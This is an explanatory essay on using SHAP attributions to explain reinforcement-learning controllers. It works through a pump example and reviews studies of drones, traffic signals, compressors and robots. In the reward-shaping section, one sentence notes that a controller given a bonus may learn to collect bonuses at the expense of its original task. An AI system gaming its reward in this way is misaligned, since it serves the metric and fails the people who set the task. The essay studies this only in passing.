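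Some methods with the 2017 properties are not weighted averages of this kind, a possibility the comment leaves open. For example, a method could take the SHAP values for any two-feature model, subtract 6 from the first feature's value and add 6 to the second's. The total is unchanged, so local accuracy holds. The shift is the same for every model, so consistency holds as well. At (1, 1), this method gives 1 to the tank level and 8 to the power price, reversing the ranking. It would also give −6 and 6 to the features of a network whose output never changes, which no average over orders could do.

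Adding symmetry rules out all these alternatives and makes the theorem true. Van Batenburg proves the corrected version, with symmetry applied only to features present in the input. Without that restriction, a present feature that is interchangeable with a missing one would have to get zero, because missing features must get zero. The restriction makes no difference for a DQN with a complete set of readings. SHAP values satisfy symmetry, so they are the only attributions that meet all the conditions, but the case for them needs one more assumption than the 2017 paper states. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* restated the version without symmetry as recently as 2026.

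Symmetry is an attractive but not inevitable assumption. In the comment's example, an analyst estimates the chance that a health-care worker has COVID-19 from three facts: no dry cough, a fever and a positive nasal swab. The fever raises the estimate from 10% to 20% if it comes first, but only from 96% to 99% if the analyst already knows the swab result. Averaged over all six orders, the fever contributes about 7 percentage points. If the swab always came last, the fever would contribute 10. Since clinics rarely take a swab before checking for a fever, weighting all orders equally may understate how useful the fever check is.

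A DQN usually receives all its features at once, so they have no order of measurement. Weighting all feature orderings equally is therefore a reasonable default, unless the engineer has another reason to put one feature before another, such as knowing that one causes the other.

### What goes wrong without each property

Without local accuracy, the baseline and the contributions do not add up to the network's output. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for this, because it sets its regression weights by rule of thumb and so violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

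This can happen with the pump, whose four coalition values at (1, 1) are 10, 16, 11 and 19. An ordinary regression that weights them equally gives an intercept of 9.5 and contributions of 7 and 2, which total 18.5 rather than 19. Giving more weight to the full coalition narrows the gap, but no finite weight closes it, so Kernel SHAP makes the fit match that coalition exactly. If a controller's two best actions differ in value by only 0.3, a gap of 0.5 is larger than the difference that decides the action, even though it is small next to 19.

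Without the missingness property, a method could credit a sensor that supplied no reading and subtract the same amount from the others, leaving the total correct. None of the six earlier methods credits a missing sensor in this way.

Violations of consistency are harder to spot, because the contributions can still sum to the correct total. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) gives the example of the Saabas method for decision trees, which satisfies local accuracy and missingness but not consistency. The method follows an input through the tree and, at each split, credits the tested feature with the change in the average prediction.

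Suppose one tree computes the pump's Q(run) and tests the tank level first. At (1, 1), the average output moves from 10 to 16 and then to 19, so the power price gets a credit of 3. A second tree computes the same formula with $2x_2$ in place of $x_2$, and tests the power price first. Its average output moves from 10 to 12 and then to 20, so the power price gets a credit of 2. The power price's marginal contributions have risen from 1 and 3 to 2 and 4, but its credit has fallen. Anyone comparing these credits would wrongly conclude that the first tree depends more on the power price.

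Saabas values violate consistency because the order in which they add features changes from tree to tree. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) says this happens because they do not average over all feature orders, but a single order used for every model is consistent without averaging.

Lundberg and Lee also checked whether SHAP values match human judgement. They recruited people online and asked them to divide credit in two small examples. In the first, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. In the second, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and together they earned a dollar for each question the best of them answered correctly. The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars, because the top two men equally split the four dollars that either could have earned alone, and the best man gets the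 fifth, which only he could have earned. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

This is some evidence that SHAP divides credit in a way that people find natural. It is much weaker evidence that the feature with the largest share matters most, because participants were not asked that. The sickness score shows how much a feature's share can differ from the effect of removing it. A patient with both symptoms has a score of 2, and each symptom gets a share of +1, but removing either symptom would raise the score to 5.

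### From fair shares to a ranking

At (1, 1), the SHAP values for running the pump are 7 for the tank level and 2 for the power price. Local accuracy does not determine this ranking, because contributions of 9 and 0, or 0 and 9, would also add up to 19 with the base value of 10. Missingness does not determine it either, because neither feature is missing.

Consistency may seem more promising, but it compares one feature across two models. Suppose the engineer trains the pump controller for longer and saves a second checkpoint, which is a copy of the network at a later stage of training. In this checkpoint, Q(run) has $3x_2$ in place of $x_2$ and is otherwise the same. At (1, 1), the two checkpoints compare as follows:

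| | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Q(run) | 19 | 21 |
| Tank level adds | 6 or 8 | 6 or 8 |
| SHAP value of tank level | 7 | 7 |
| Power price adds | 1 or 3 | 3 or 5 |
| SHAP value of power price | 2 | 4 |

The power price adds more to every coalition at the second checkpoint than at the first, so under consistency, its value cannot fall, and it rises from 2 to 4. The tank level adds the same amount at both checkpoints, so its value must stay at 7. These requirements apply to each feature separately and don't determine which feature ranks higher. A method that shifts 6 units from the tank level to the power price is just as consistent, but it gives them values of 1 and 8 at the first checkpoint and 1 and 10 at the second, ranking the power price first both times.

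Consistency also applies to two outputs of the same DQN, since both are functions of the same features. At (1, 1), the power price adds 1 or 3 to Q(run) and −1 or 1 to Q(stop), so its SHAP value must be at least as large for running (2) as for stopping (0). This guarantee helps an engineer who wants to know which action a feature favours, but it covers only one feature at a time.

Even for one feature, the consistency guarantee applies only if the feature's contribution changes in the same direction in every coalition. In a controller with 20 features, each feature can join 524,288 coalitions of the others. Further training usually changes many weights at once. If a feature then adds more to some coalitions and less to others, its SHAP value can rise or fall without violating consistency.

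Another problem for rankings by mean absolute SHAP is that consistency concerns signed values. In the state (−1, −1), where the tank is low and power is expensive, the tank level adds −6 or −4 to Q(run), and its SHAP value is −5. Suppose training reduces the term $6x_1$ to $2x_1$. The tank level then adds −2 or 0, and its SHAP value is −1. Because both contributions rise, consistency requires that the SHAP value not fall, and it rises from −5 to −1. But its size shrinks from 5 to 1. Over all four states, the tank level's mean absolute SHAP value drops from 6 to 2.

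Published descriptions of consistency sometimes greatly overstate what it guarantees. Kalyakulina, Yusipov and colleagues (2023), in *Small immunological clocks identified by deep learning and gradient boosting*, write that features "truly important to one model's predictions versus another are always assigned higher importance". Consistency guarantees only that if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in one model as in another, its signed value will not be lower in the first model. It does not define true importance.

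The difference matters because Kalyakulina and colleagues used SHAP to rank features within models. They trained models to predict people's age from 46 immune-system measurements, then kept the ten with the highest mean absolute SHAP values. Their best model with only those ten was off by an average of 6.94 years on separate test data. That test result is good evidence that the ten measurements carry a lot of information about age, which consistency could not have shown.

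### When one feature must rank above another

Defenders of SHAP have a better reply. Symmetry and consistency together do allow some comparisons within a single model. If feature $i$ adds at least as much as feature $j$ to every coalition that contains neither, then $i$'s Shapley value is at least as large as $j$'s. This follows from subtracting one Shapley formula from the other and collecting terms:

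$$\phi_i - \phi_j = \sum_{K \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|K|!\,(n-|K|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\left[v(K \cup \{i\}) - v(K \cup \{j\})\right].$$

All the weights are positive, so if no bracketed term is negative, the difference cannot be negative. For the pump, the only coalition that contains neither feature is the empty one, and its weight is 1. The difference between the SHAP values at (1, 1) is therefore the difference between the two single-feature predictions, 16 − 11 = 5, which matches 7 − 2. In the second checkpoint, it is 16 − 13 = 3, which matches 7 − 4.

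This gives a ranking a clear meaning. The tank level ranks above the power price because learning the tank level raises the predicted return by more, whatever else is known. In a network without interactions, we can order every pair of features this way, since each feature adds the same amount to every coalition. Lundberg and Lee show that if the network is linear and the features are independent, this amount is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i])$, the feature's weight times its difference from its average.

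With interactions, the condition quickly becomes demanding. For 20 features, it requires 262,144 comparisons for each of 190 pairs, and a single comparison that goes the other way breaks it. Suppose the pump had a third feature, the demand for water. If demand is unknown, learning the tank level raises the prediction by 4 more than learning the power price does. If demand is known, learning the power price raises it by 2 more. Each case has a weight of 1/2, so the tank level's SHAP value is higher by 4/2 − 2/2 = 1. The tank level ranks above the power price only because its advantage in the first case is larger than its disadvantage in the second.

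SHAP scores can satisfy the axioms and still give poor results. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) reports arbitrarily many classifiers with yes-or-no inputs whose SHAP scores must be considered unsatisfactory, and finds the same problem in regression models, including smooth ones. These scores are Shapley values, so they satisfy symmetry, consistency and local accuracy.

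The ordering result also concerns signed values, so it does not directly support a ranking by size. In the state (1, −1), where the tank level is comfortable and power is expensive, the prediction is 16 if only the tank level is known and 9 if only the power price is known. The result therefore places the tank level's SHAP value of 5 above the power price's −2. It would also place 5 above −8, although −8 is larger in absolute value. Two features can be ranked by size in one state if the condition holds and neither feature ever lowers the prediction, or if the mirror-image condition holds and neither ever raises it. A ranking by mean absolute SHAP is guaranteed only if one of these pairs of conditions holds in every state of the sample. Neither pair holds for the pump at (1, −1), where the tank level raises the prediction and the power price lowers it, so the tank level's lead of 6 to 1 comes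 from the arithmetic of this particular network and not from the axioms.

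## How engineers read SHAP rankings of controllers

Engineers who publish SHAP rankings of controllers compare them with what they know about the machine, and seldom use the axioms to defend them. They see it as a reason to trust the controller if the top features are the ones an expert would watch, and they suspect a fault if an odd feature ranks first. For the pump, the tank level's average contribution is six times that of the power price, which most engineers would find reassuring because the pump is there to fill the tank.

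In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* (2021), Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering say that interpretability helps people trust a model, check that it works as expected, improve it by comparing it with expert knowledge, and learn something new from it.

Liessner and colleagues' example is a simulated car that has to cover a single-lane route with little energy. They used DDPG rather than a DQN. DDPG is an algorithm for continuous actions whose network outputs the action itself, here from −1 for full braking to 1 for full acceleration. Seven features describe the car's speed, its last acceleration, and the current and upcoming speed limits. At one point on the track the output was 1.0. The current speed limit contributed 1.45, the most of any feature, while the others on balance lowered the output. Liessner and colleagues conclude that the car is accelerating fully "mainly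 because of the high speed limit", which any driver would find sensible. Because the network outputs the action, a feature's contribution to the output is also its contribution to the action. A DQN outputs predicted returns, so using SHAP contributions to explain its actions needs a separate argument.

SHAP spread quickly through control engineering. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that most work with model-agnostic methods uses SHAP, including work on traffic lights and cranes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied it to the emergency control of power grids in *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control*.

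### A drone choosing base stations

In *Explainable AI for UAV Mobility Management*, Meer, Hörmann and colleagues (2025) trained a DQN to decide which base station of a mobile network a drone should connect to. A flying drone has line of sight to many stations, so ordinary rules make it switch too often, and each switch, or handover, risks losing data. The input features are the drone's position, the amount of data waiting in its buffer, the current station, and the strength and quality of the signals from the strongest candidates. Each action connects the drone to one station. The reward favours a short queue and a good signal and penalises handovers. In simulation, the DQN made a median of 12 handovers, compared with 75 for a conventional method with fixed settings and 32 for a model-based one.

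They explained the network using Deep SHAP with background states from the simulation, but did not report how many. In their formula, the payoff is the choice of station, but the calculation divides up the "logit" of each action. A logit is normally a raw score that a network then converts into a probability. A DQN has no such step, so these scores are Q-values.

The buffer queue ranked first and position second, with signal quality and signal strength lower down. This fits what the designers expected. They had added the buffer as an input because a drone with an empty buffer can put off a handover, while one with a full buffer needs a strong station soon. When they repeated the analysis on data from about 90 real flights, the order of the signal features changed, but the same two features led. Meer and colleagues write that this consistency "suggests their fundamental role in the underlying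 process being modeled".

The repeat makes it less likely that the top of the ranking is a quirk of the simulated states, but it does not test whether the buffer reading plays a fundamental role. Testing that claim would have required changing the buffer reading in a given state and seeing whether the drone picked another station.

The direction of the buffer's effect is harder to reconcile with domain knowledge than its rank. The reward contains a term proportional to $1/(1+q)$, where $q$ is the queue after the action. With a weight of 1, this term is 1 for an empty buffer and 0.1 for a queue of 9. Other things being equal, a full buffer should therefore lower the predicted return of every action, but Meer and colleagues report that high buffer values raised the output in both datasets. There may be a harmless reason, such as the way they scaled the input, or the network may have learned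 something wrong. An engineer who checked only whether the buffer belonged at the top would miss this discrepancy, and a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values would not show it because such charts discard the sign.

The waterfall plot of a single state also differs from the overall ranking, with position making the largest contribution and lowering the output. A feature's average rank is thus a poor guide to why the controller made a particular decision, which is often what an operator wants to know.

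Meer and colleagues also pass the SHAP values to a language model that writes explanations for network operators. Their sample explanation attributes a handover to a 40% stronger signal at the new station and adds that an empty buffer kept the disruption small. This wording makes a share of a Q-value the cause of a decision. Meer and colleagues propose fixed templates, confidence scores and human review to catch the language model's errors, but an explanation that reports a SHAP value correctly and misinterprets it could easily pass these checks.

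### Traffic lights and video games

Traffic engineers have used SHAP on deep Q-learning since at least 2021, when Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan published *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*. They used it to show the impact of each feature on each action of a signal controller. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* identifies the variant as Deep SHAP. The project's code, ramos-ai's *Explainable DeepRL Traffic Lights*, includes a script that runs a DQN in the traffic simulator CityFlow. Compared with fixed-time signals, the controller improved travel time by 21.49%, waiting time by 27.97% and speed by 20.87%.

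Schreiber and colleagues argue that explaining every action helps people understand how the controller behaves in different traffic conditions. This is more informative than explaining only one output, since an engineer can see whether a long queue raises the score for one green phase more than for another. The improvements in traffic flow are evidence about the controller but not about the explanations, because a wrong explanation would not change the travel times.

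Engineers make the same argument from agreement when they use explanation methods other than SHAP. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) trained their controller with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts a policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values. They examined the controller's attention weights, which set how heavily the network weighs information from each lane. They report that these weights "align precisely with established traffic engineering principles", and they present the design as auditable and trustworthy.

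*SPOTting the Future* (2026) requires more of an explanation because, in its traffic-signal study, the explanation has to help a human operator decide whether to follow or override each recommendation. The paper reports that its method, which looks ahead in time, reveals warning signs that SHAP misses by explaining one time step on its own. The evidence comes from a disruption scenario designed to expose this weakness, so it shows that SHAP can miss such signs but not how often it does. Still, a ranking that matches traffic engineering on average may be of little use to an operator in the few minutes when a lane is blocked.

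For controllers that play video games from the screen, the features are pixels, and a heatmap replaces the ranked list. Sullivan and Longo (2023), in *Optimizing Deep Q-Learning Experience Replay with SHAP Explanations*, trained deep Q-learning controllers in 23 simulations, 20 of them Atari games. In the games, each state consists of ten greyscale images of 80 by 80 pixels, or 64,000 inputs. The network outputs Q-values, and the controller picks its action at random, favouring actions with higher Q-values. Sullivan and Longo applied the SHAP library's version of Deep SHAP to stored experiences held out of training.

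Sullivan and Longo conclude from the heatmap for Space Invaders, a game in which the player shoots at rows of descending aliens, that the agent "has learned enemy location & movement". This is plausible because good play depends on both, but their statistical tests don't check it. Those tests measure whether a smaller replay memory changes the reward, and Sullivan and Longo use the results to argue that the memory could shrink by more than 40% in 18 of the 23 simulations. The heatmap could look much the same if the network responded to any bright shape in that part of the screen. They could test whether the network uses movement by shuffling the ten images and seeing whether the Q-values change. The journal version, *Explaining Deep Q-Learning Experience Replay with SHapley Additive exPlanations* (2023), also uses SHAP to relate the controller's decisions to the mechanics of the game.

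### Training a controller to have good explanations

In all these cases the engineers trained the controller first and explained it afterwards. *Optimizing Explainable Deep Q-Learning via SHAP, LIME, & Policy Visualization* (Wendimu, 2025) instead used SHAP and LIME during training to shape the reward of a deep Q-learning controller. In CartPole, a standard task in which the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, this controller earned an average reward of 190, compared with 130 for an ordinary controller. LIME's fidelity score, which usually measures how closely LIME's simple model reproduces the network's output, rose from 63.5% to 87.2%.

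However, such training weakens the argument from agreement. When a controller is rewarded only for doing its job, a sensible explanation is informative partly because the controller wasn't trained to produce it. If the reward also favours certain explanations, a sensible one may show only that the training worked. Wendimu also reports gains in the task reward, which is a point in favour of the method, but better performance does not make the explanation an independent check.

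### Checking a ranking against other evidence

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, present a SHAP ranking alongside two other kinds of evidence. Their controller, trained with PPO rather than as a DQN, runs a tool factory's air compressors by outputting a setpoint for each one. The features are the air pressure, a forecast of demand for the next one, three or five time steps, and the current level of each compressor. On a representative day of factory data, the controller used about 4% less energy than the installed one and kept the pressure below the 8 bar limit.

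The SHAP analysis used 1,024 random background states and 120 test states. Pressure ranked first in all four configurations tested, and the forecast for the next step usually came second. A compressor engineer would expect this, because pressure shows whether supply currently matches demand and the forecast shows what is coming.

Bezold and colleagues then computed gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in one feature changes the output, and averaged their sizes over 800 random states. Pressure again came first, and the gradient ranking mostly agreed with the SHAP ranking. The exception was the configuration with three compressors and a three-step forecast, where one compressor's level ranked above the next-step forecast under SHAP, but every compressor level ranked below it under the gradients. The researchers see the overall agreement as "robust evidence" that pressure and forecasts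 govern the policy.

It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two methods have much in common. In a linear network with independent features, a SHAP value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, and the gradient is the weight itself. The plots in the paper show a nearly straight-line relation for both leading features. In the linear case, the rankings can differ only if some features vary more than others. In one configuration, the pressure input ran from about −0.3 to 0.3, while forecasts can range from 0 to 1. With invented weights of 4 and 1 and values spread evenly over those ranges, the scores would be:

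| | Pressure | Next-step forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 4 | 1 |
| Average distance from the mean | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.60 | 0.25 |

In Bezold and colleagues' results, pressure leads by 4 to 1 on gradients and by 2.4 to 1 on SHAP values. The narrower range of the pressure input may partly explain the larger lead on gradients. The survey describes a similar comparison by Carbone, who suggests that SHAP and linear model trees, which are simpler models of a controller, "capture similar relationships between input features". Such agreement makes a calculation error less likely, but both methods could still miss the same thing.

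The other check is more independent because it examines the controller's actions without using SHAP. Bezold and colleagues held the pressure at one of five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and raised the forecast from zero to three times the maximum flow of a single compressor. At the lower pressures, the controller met a higher forecast with more compressor output. The response was smooth with one compressor and moved in steps with three, as further machines switched on. This is direct evidence that the forecast affects the action, but it doesn't confirm the whole ranking, because they did not vary the compressor levels in the same way.

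The compressor levels may also rank low partly because the explained output was the sum of all the setpoints. Suppose a reading of one compressor's level makes the controller turn that machine up by 0.3 and another down by 0.3. The sum stays the same, so the reading gets no attribution for this change, even though it determines which machine does the work. Bezold and colleagues caution that small SHAP values do not necessarily mean the compressor levels are unimportant.

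A sensible SHAP ranking should reassure engineers less the more often bad controllers produce the same ranking. Suppose an engineer thinks a controller is equally likely to be good or bad, and SHAP has a 90% chance of ranking the expected feature first if the controller is good. If that chance is 10% for a bad controller, seeing the expected feature ranked first raises the probability that the controller is good from 50% to 90%. If it is 60% for a bad controller, the probability rises only to 60%.

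In the configuration with three compressors and a three-step forecast, Bezold and colleagues also ranked the features for a controller that had gone through only five training iterations. A compressor level ranked first, ahead of pressure. At least one bad controller therefore produced a different ranking, which supports the practitioners' case. But this was an easy test, because nobody would install a controller at that stage. Fully trained controllers with a known fault, such as a mistake in the reward, would be a harder test.

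They also conclude from the comparison that the compressor level was "incorrectly identified" as the most relevant input, and that feature attributions are meaningful only once a controller has learned plausible behaviour. But the ranking may have been correct, since a nearly untrained network can depend most on an input that should matter little. Also, if engineers accept sensible rankings as evidence of a sound controller and dismiss odd ones as uninformative, they can no longer use SHAP to find faults.

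### When the attributions look wrong

In *Using Shapley Additive Explanations to Explain a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Remman and Lekkas (2024) trained a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, to navigate a simulated environment using laser distance readings. They used Soft Actor-Critic, which is not a DQN algorithm, and coloured each laser reading by its SHAP value. Many contributions made sense. For example, an obstacle on the left favoured a turn to the right. Others fitted no recognisable pattern, which led Remman and Lekkas to suspect that the policy had overfitted to the map and that the robot was recognising its surroundings instead of responding to obstacles.

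The practitioners' claim that surprises expose faults looks stronger here than their claim about trust. A robot that had memorised a map could do well in every test on that map, so its reward would not reveal the problem. The SHAP values were a sign of possible memorisation, but could not confirm it. The obvious next step is to run the robot on an unfamiliar map. Remman and Lekkas also suggest training it in varied environments, to see whether it then prioritises avoiding obstacles and its SHAP values become easier to interpret.

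They also found that the SHAP values varied strongly when the input data changed only slightly, and left the reasons to later work. This is a practical problem for an operator because laser readings always contain some noise. The reading ranked most important could change from one moment to the next even when the robot and the obstacles had barely moved.

The variation may be sampling error if the calculation samples coalitions. It may also arise because the network's output changes sharply with small changes in its input, in which case the SHAP values reflect a real property of the controller. Or the output may be steady in the states the robot encounters and change sharply only for the mixtures of current and background readings that SHAP feeds the network. Recording the action alongside the SHAP values would help distinguish the last two causes. If the action hardly changes while the exact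 SHAP values jump, the jumps must come from the mixtures, because the contributions still have to add up to nearly the same total.

Remman and Lekkas averaged the SHAP values within clusters of neighbouring laser readings, which made the pictures easier to read. A global ranking averages over many states, which smooths out even more of the variation. The ranking can therefore stay the same across samples of states even if sensor noise would change the explanation of any single decision.

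## Does a large share of a Q-value mean influence on the action?

SHAP divides a predicted return among the features, and a feature can change that prediction without changing the action. But an operator who reads a SHAP ranking usually wants to know which features determine what the controller does. The drone's written explanation, for example, gave signal strength as the reason for a handover.

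Beechey and colleagues made this criticism in their 2023 paper and extended it in 2025. They accept Shapley values and their axioms, and object only to the choice of payoff. The axioms leave that choice open, so the engineer has to choose a payoff that matches the question.

### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

In their 2025 framework, Beechey and colleagues separate three things to explain about a controller: the action it takes, the return that results, and the return that an estimate predicts. Each gives a game with the same players, the features of the current state $s$, but a different characteristic function.

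In the behaviour game, a coalition $K$ is worth the probability that the controller takes action $a$ when it knows only the features in $K$:

$$v_{\text{beh}}(K) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi(S,a) \mid S_K = s_K\right].$$

The average covers the states the controller visits that match the known features. Beechey and colleagues prove that the averaged policy is the closest to the original, in mean squared error, of all policies limited to those features.

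In the outcome game, a coalition is worth the return that the controller would actually get:

$$v_{\text{out}}(K) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_K}\left[G_t \mid S_t = s\right].$$

Here $\mu_K$ is a policy that chooses its action in state $s$ using only the features in $K$, and follows the original policy in every other state. A feature gets credit if using it leads to actions with a higher return.

In the prediction game, a coalition is worth the best estimate of the return that someone could make from the known features. For a Q-value, this is

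$$v_{\text{pred}}(K) = \mathbb{E}\left[Q(S,a) \mid S_K = s_K\right].$$

Hiding a feature in this game makes the estimate less accurate, but the estimate still describes a controller that sees every feature, so the calculation doesn't show what the controller would do without the feature. SHAP applied to a Q-value uses this game, usually with a different rule for filling in unknown features. Beechey and colleagues put the SHAP studies of power grids and traffic lights in this category, and warn against interpreting those studies' results as explanations of behaviour.

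### Cases in which the answers differ

One of their examples is the small grid described earlier, where the row has a SHAP value of −0.5 for moving north. North is the best move in every square of that grid, so the controller goes north whether or not it is given its row. From the square being explained, its return is 8 either way. The row's contributions to behaviour and outcome are therefore both 0, and the −0.5 helps only in predicting the return.

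The opposite happens in Tic-Tac-Toe. The controller plays X against an opponent that never makes a mistake, so every game ends in a draw, worth 0, if the controller also plays perfectly. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the controller must block or lose. All nine squares have a prediction contribution of 0, because the predicted return is 0 in every state. In the outcome game, the opponent's two marks have the largest contributions, since a controller that couldn't observe them might fail to block.

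This example is weaker evidence about DQNs than the grid is. It divides the value of the state, which assumes the best move is played, whereas a DQN has a separate output for each move. The output for the blocking square would be 0 in this position, but −1 in any position where taking that square loses. If the background data include such positions, the base value is below 0 and the contributions to this output add up to a positive number. SHAP could then assign some of that total to the two marks. The grid example does not have this problem, because it divides the Q-value for moving north.

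Another example separates all three games. A vehicle follows road signs that show a direction and a distance. At the first junction the sign points right and shows 10 miles, and at the second it points left and shows 2 miles. Each turn costs 1 and reaching the destination earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Both turns at the first junction lead to equally short routes, but a wrong turn at the second takes the vehicle off the map and ends the trip with a return of −1. Direction and distance have the same contribution in each case:

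| Junction and action | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, turning right | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second, turning left | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

The vehicle makes half its decisions at each junction, so without either reading it turns right with probability 0.5. Either reading identifies the junction and raises this to 1. Each feature therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of 0.25. The predicted return falls from 8.5 to 8 in the same way, so each feature contributes −0.25 to it. The outcome contributions are 0 at the first junction because either turn earns 8. At the second, a vehicle without readings would earn 4 on average, and either reading raises this to 9.

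Information that the controller needs can even lower the prediction. Beechey and colleagues trained a controller to play a small version of Mastermind, in which it has three attempts to guess a two-letter code of As and Bs and loses 1 point for each wrong guess. The controller guesses AA and learns that exactly one letter is right, which leaves AB and BA. This clue has large positive contributions to behaviour and outcome, because the next guess depends on it. Its contribution to the prediction is large and negative, because the controller would have known the code if neither letter had been right.

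They also examined Minesweeper on a 4 by 4 board with two mines. One numbered square was the only clue that located the second mine, and it contributed most to both behaviour and outcome. In the prediction game, opened squares generally had positive contributions and unopened squares negative ones. Boards with more open squares tend to have higher expected returns, so this pattern reflects how well the game is going. An operator could not use it to find the clue behind the next move.

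### The pump's top-ranked feature never changes its action

The pump shows what this means for a DQN. The controller runs the pump whenever Q(run) exceeds Q(stop), and subtracting one formula from the other gives

$$Q(\text{run}) - Q(\text{stop}) = 2x_2.$$

The controller runs the pump when power is cheap and stops it when power is expensive, regardless of the tank level.

By linearity, the contributions to this difference are the contributions to Q(run) minus those to Q(stop). At (1, 1), they are 7 − 7 = 0 for the tank level and 2 − 0 = 2 for the power price. The table compares this with the other possible payoffs in the same state:

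| Payoff | Neither known | Tank level only | Power price only | Both known | Tank level's share | Power price's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(run) | 10 | 16 | 11 | 19 | 7 | 2 |
| Q(run) − Q(stop) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Probability of running | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Return achieved | 18 | 18 | 19 | 19 | 0 | 1 |

The last row assumes that the Q-values are accurate and that the controller acts on partial information only once. Without either feature, the controller runs the pump half the time and earns an average return of (19 + 17)/2 = 18. With the price, the average return rises to 19.

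A direct test matches the last three rows. The tank level ranks first for both Q(run) and Q(stop), but changing it does not change the action in any of the four states, while changing the power price changes the action in all four.

An engineer reassured by the ranking would have missed a serious fault. This controller leaves the pump off when the tank is low and power is expensive. It would do so no matter how far the returns for a low tank fell, as long as they fell equally for both actions.

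The tank level cancels exactly in the pump example because the formulas were chosen that way. Exact cancellation would be a rare coincidence in a trained network, but partial cancellation is likely whenever a single action matters much less than the state. If a controller decides once a second, one second of pumping hardly changes the long-run return, while a nearly empty tank may affect rewards for hours. The Q-values of all actions then rise and fall together, and SHAP mostly divides this shared change among the features. Beechey and colleagues also compared outcome contributions with attributions of the value function in a randomly constructed grid of 80 states, and found persistent differences.

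### Same actions, different attributions

Designers often change a controller's reward to make learning easier. This is called reward shaping. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes its purpose as guiding the learner. For instance, a pump designer might add a bonus whenever the tank becomes fuller. The controller may then learn to collect bonuses at the expense of the original task.

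Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, or potential, to each state, and add to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the bonus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

They proved that this never changes the optimal policy. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe, but any other change may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

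The reason is that the bonuses along a path cancel. Over the first two steps from $s_0$, the discounted bonuses are $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$ and $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, which add up to $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_0)$. Over a long path with bounded potentials and $\gamma < 1$, the discounting shrinks the first term towards zero and leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The new Q-values are therefore

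$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the greedy action stays the same.

Ng and colleagues were writing about training, but their theorem has a consequence for SHAP. Suppose the pump's designer uses the potential $\Phi = 6x_1 + 2x_1x_2$. The shaped Q-values are

$$Q'(\text{run}) = 10 + x_2, \qquad Q'(\text{stop}) = 10 - x_2.$$

At (1, 1), the contributions to Q(run) are now 0 for the tank level and 1 for the power price, instead of 7 and 2. The two controllers take the same action in every state, but their feature rankings are opposite.

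The shaped reward moves the benefit of a full tank from the future to the present. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and cheap power, going from a low tank level to a comfortable one earns a bonus of 0.9 × 8 + 8 = 15.2. Since the controller gets this bonus on arrival, its expected return afterwards no longer depends on the tank level.

Because SHAP is linear, shaping subtracts the contributions to the potential $\Phi$ from the contributions to each Q-value. A designer can choose any $\Phi$, and can therefore give the features any contributions to Q(run) without changing the policy. The course notes *Reward Shaping* remark that setting $\Phi$ to the optimal value of each state makes the new value function zero. SHAP would then give every feature a contribution of zero to that function, as in Tic-Tac-Toe. $\Phi$ cancels in Q(run) − Q(stop), so the contributions to this difference remain 0 and 2 for every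 choice of $\Phi$.

If influence means how the action depends on the features, two controllers that always act alike must have the same influences. SHAP ranks the tank level first in one pump controller and last in the other, so its ranking must measure something else. Both explanations are correct, and they should differ because the original and shaped networks predict different returns. In practice, training with a shaped reward may also produce a slightly different policy, because the theorem concerns exact optimal solutions. But the two pump controllers act identically, and one such pair is enough to establish the point.

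### What a Q-value attribution can explain

SHAP attributions are still useful for explaining predictions. In the state (−1, 1), for example, Q(run) is well below its average, and SHAP attributes the whole shortfall to the low tank. This correctly explains to an operator why the predicted return is poor, even though the low tank does not affect the action. An alarm for drops in predicted return could usefully display these contributions.

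They can also help a developer find errors in what the network has learned. For instance, the unexpected sign of the buffer's effect in the drone study is worth investigating even if the drone still chooses good actions.

Sometimes the contributions to a predicted return also show which action the policy takes. In a dice game that Beechey and colleagues analyse, the controller may re-roll either, both or neither of two dice. After each action, the game ends with probability 0.5, and the reward is 1 if the dice then total at least 10. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. For a roll of 3 and 6, the predicted return is 0.67 against an average of 0.66. The 3 contributes −0.22 and the 6 contributes 0.23. Across all 36 rolls, a die has a negative contribution exactly when the policy re-rolls it.

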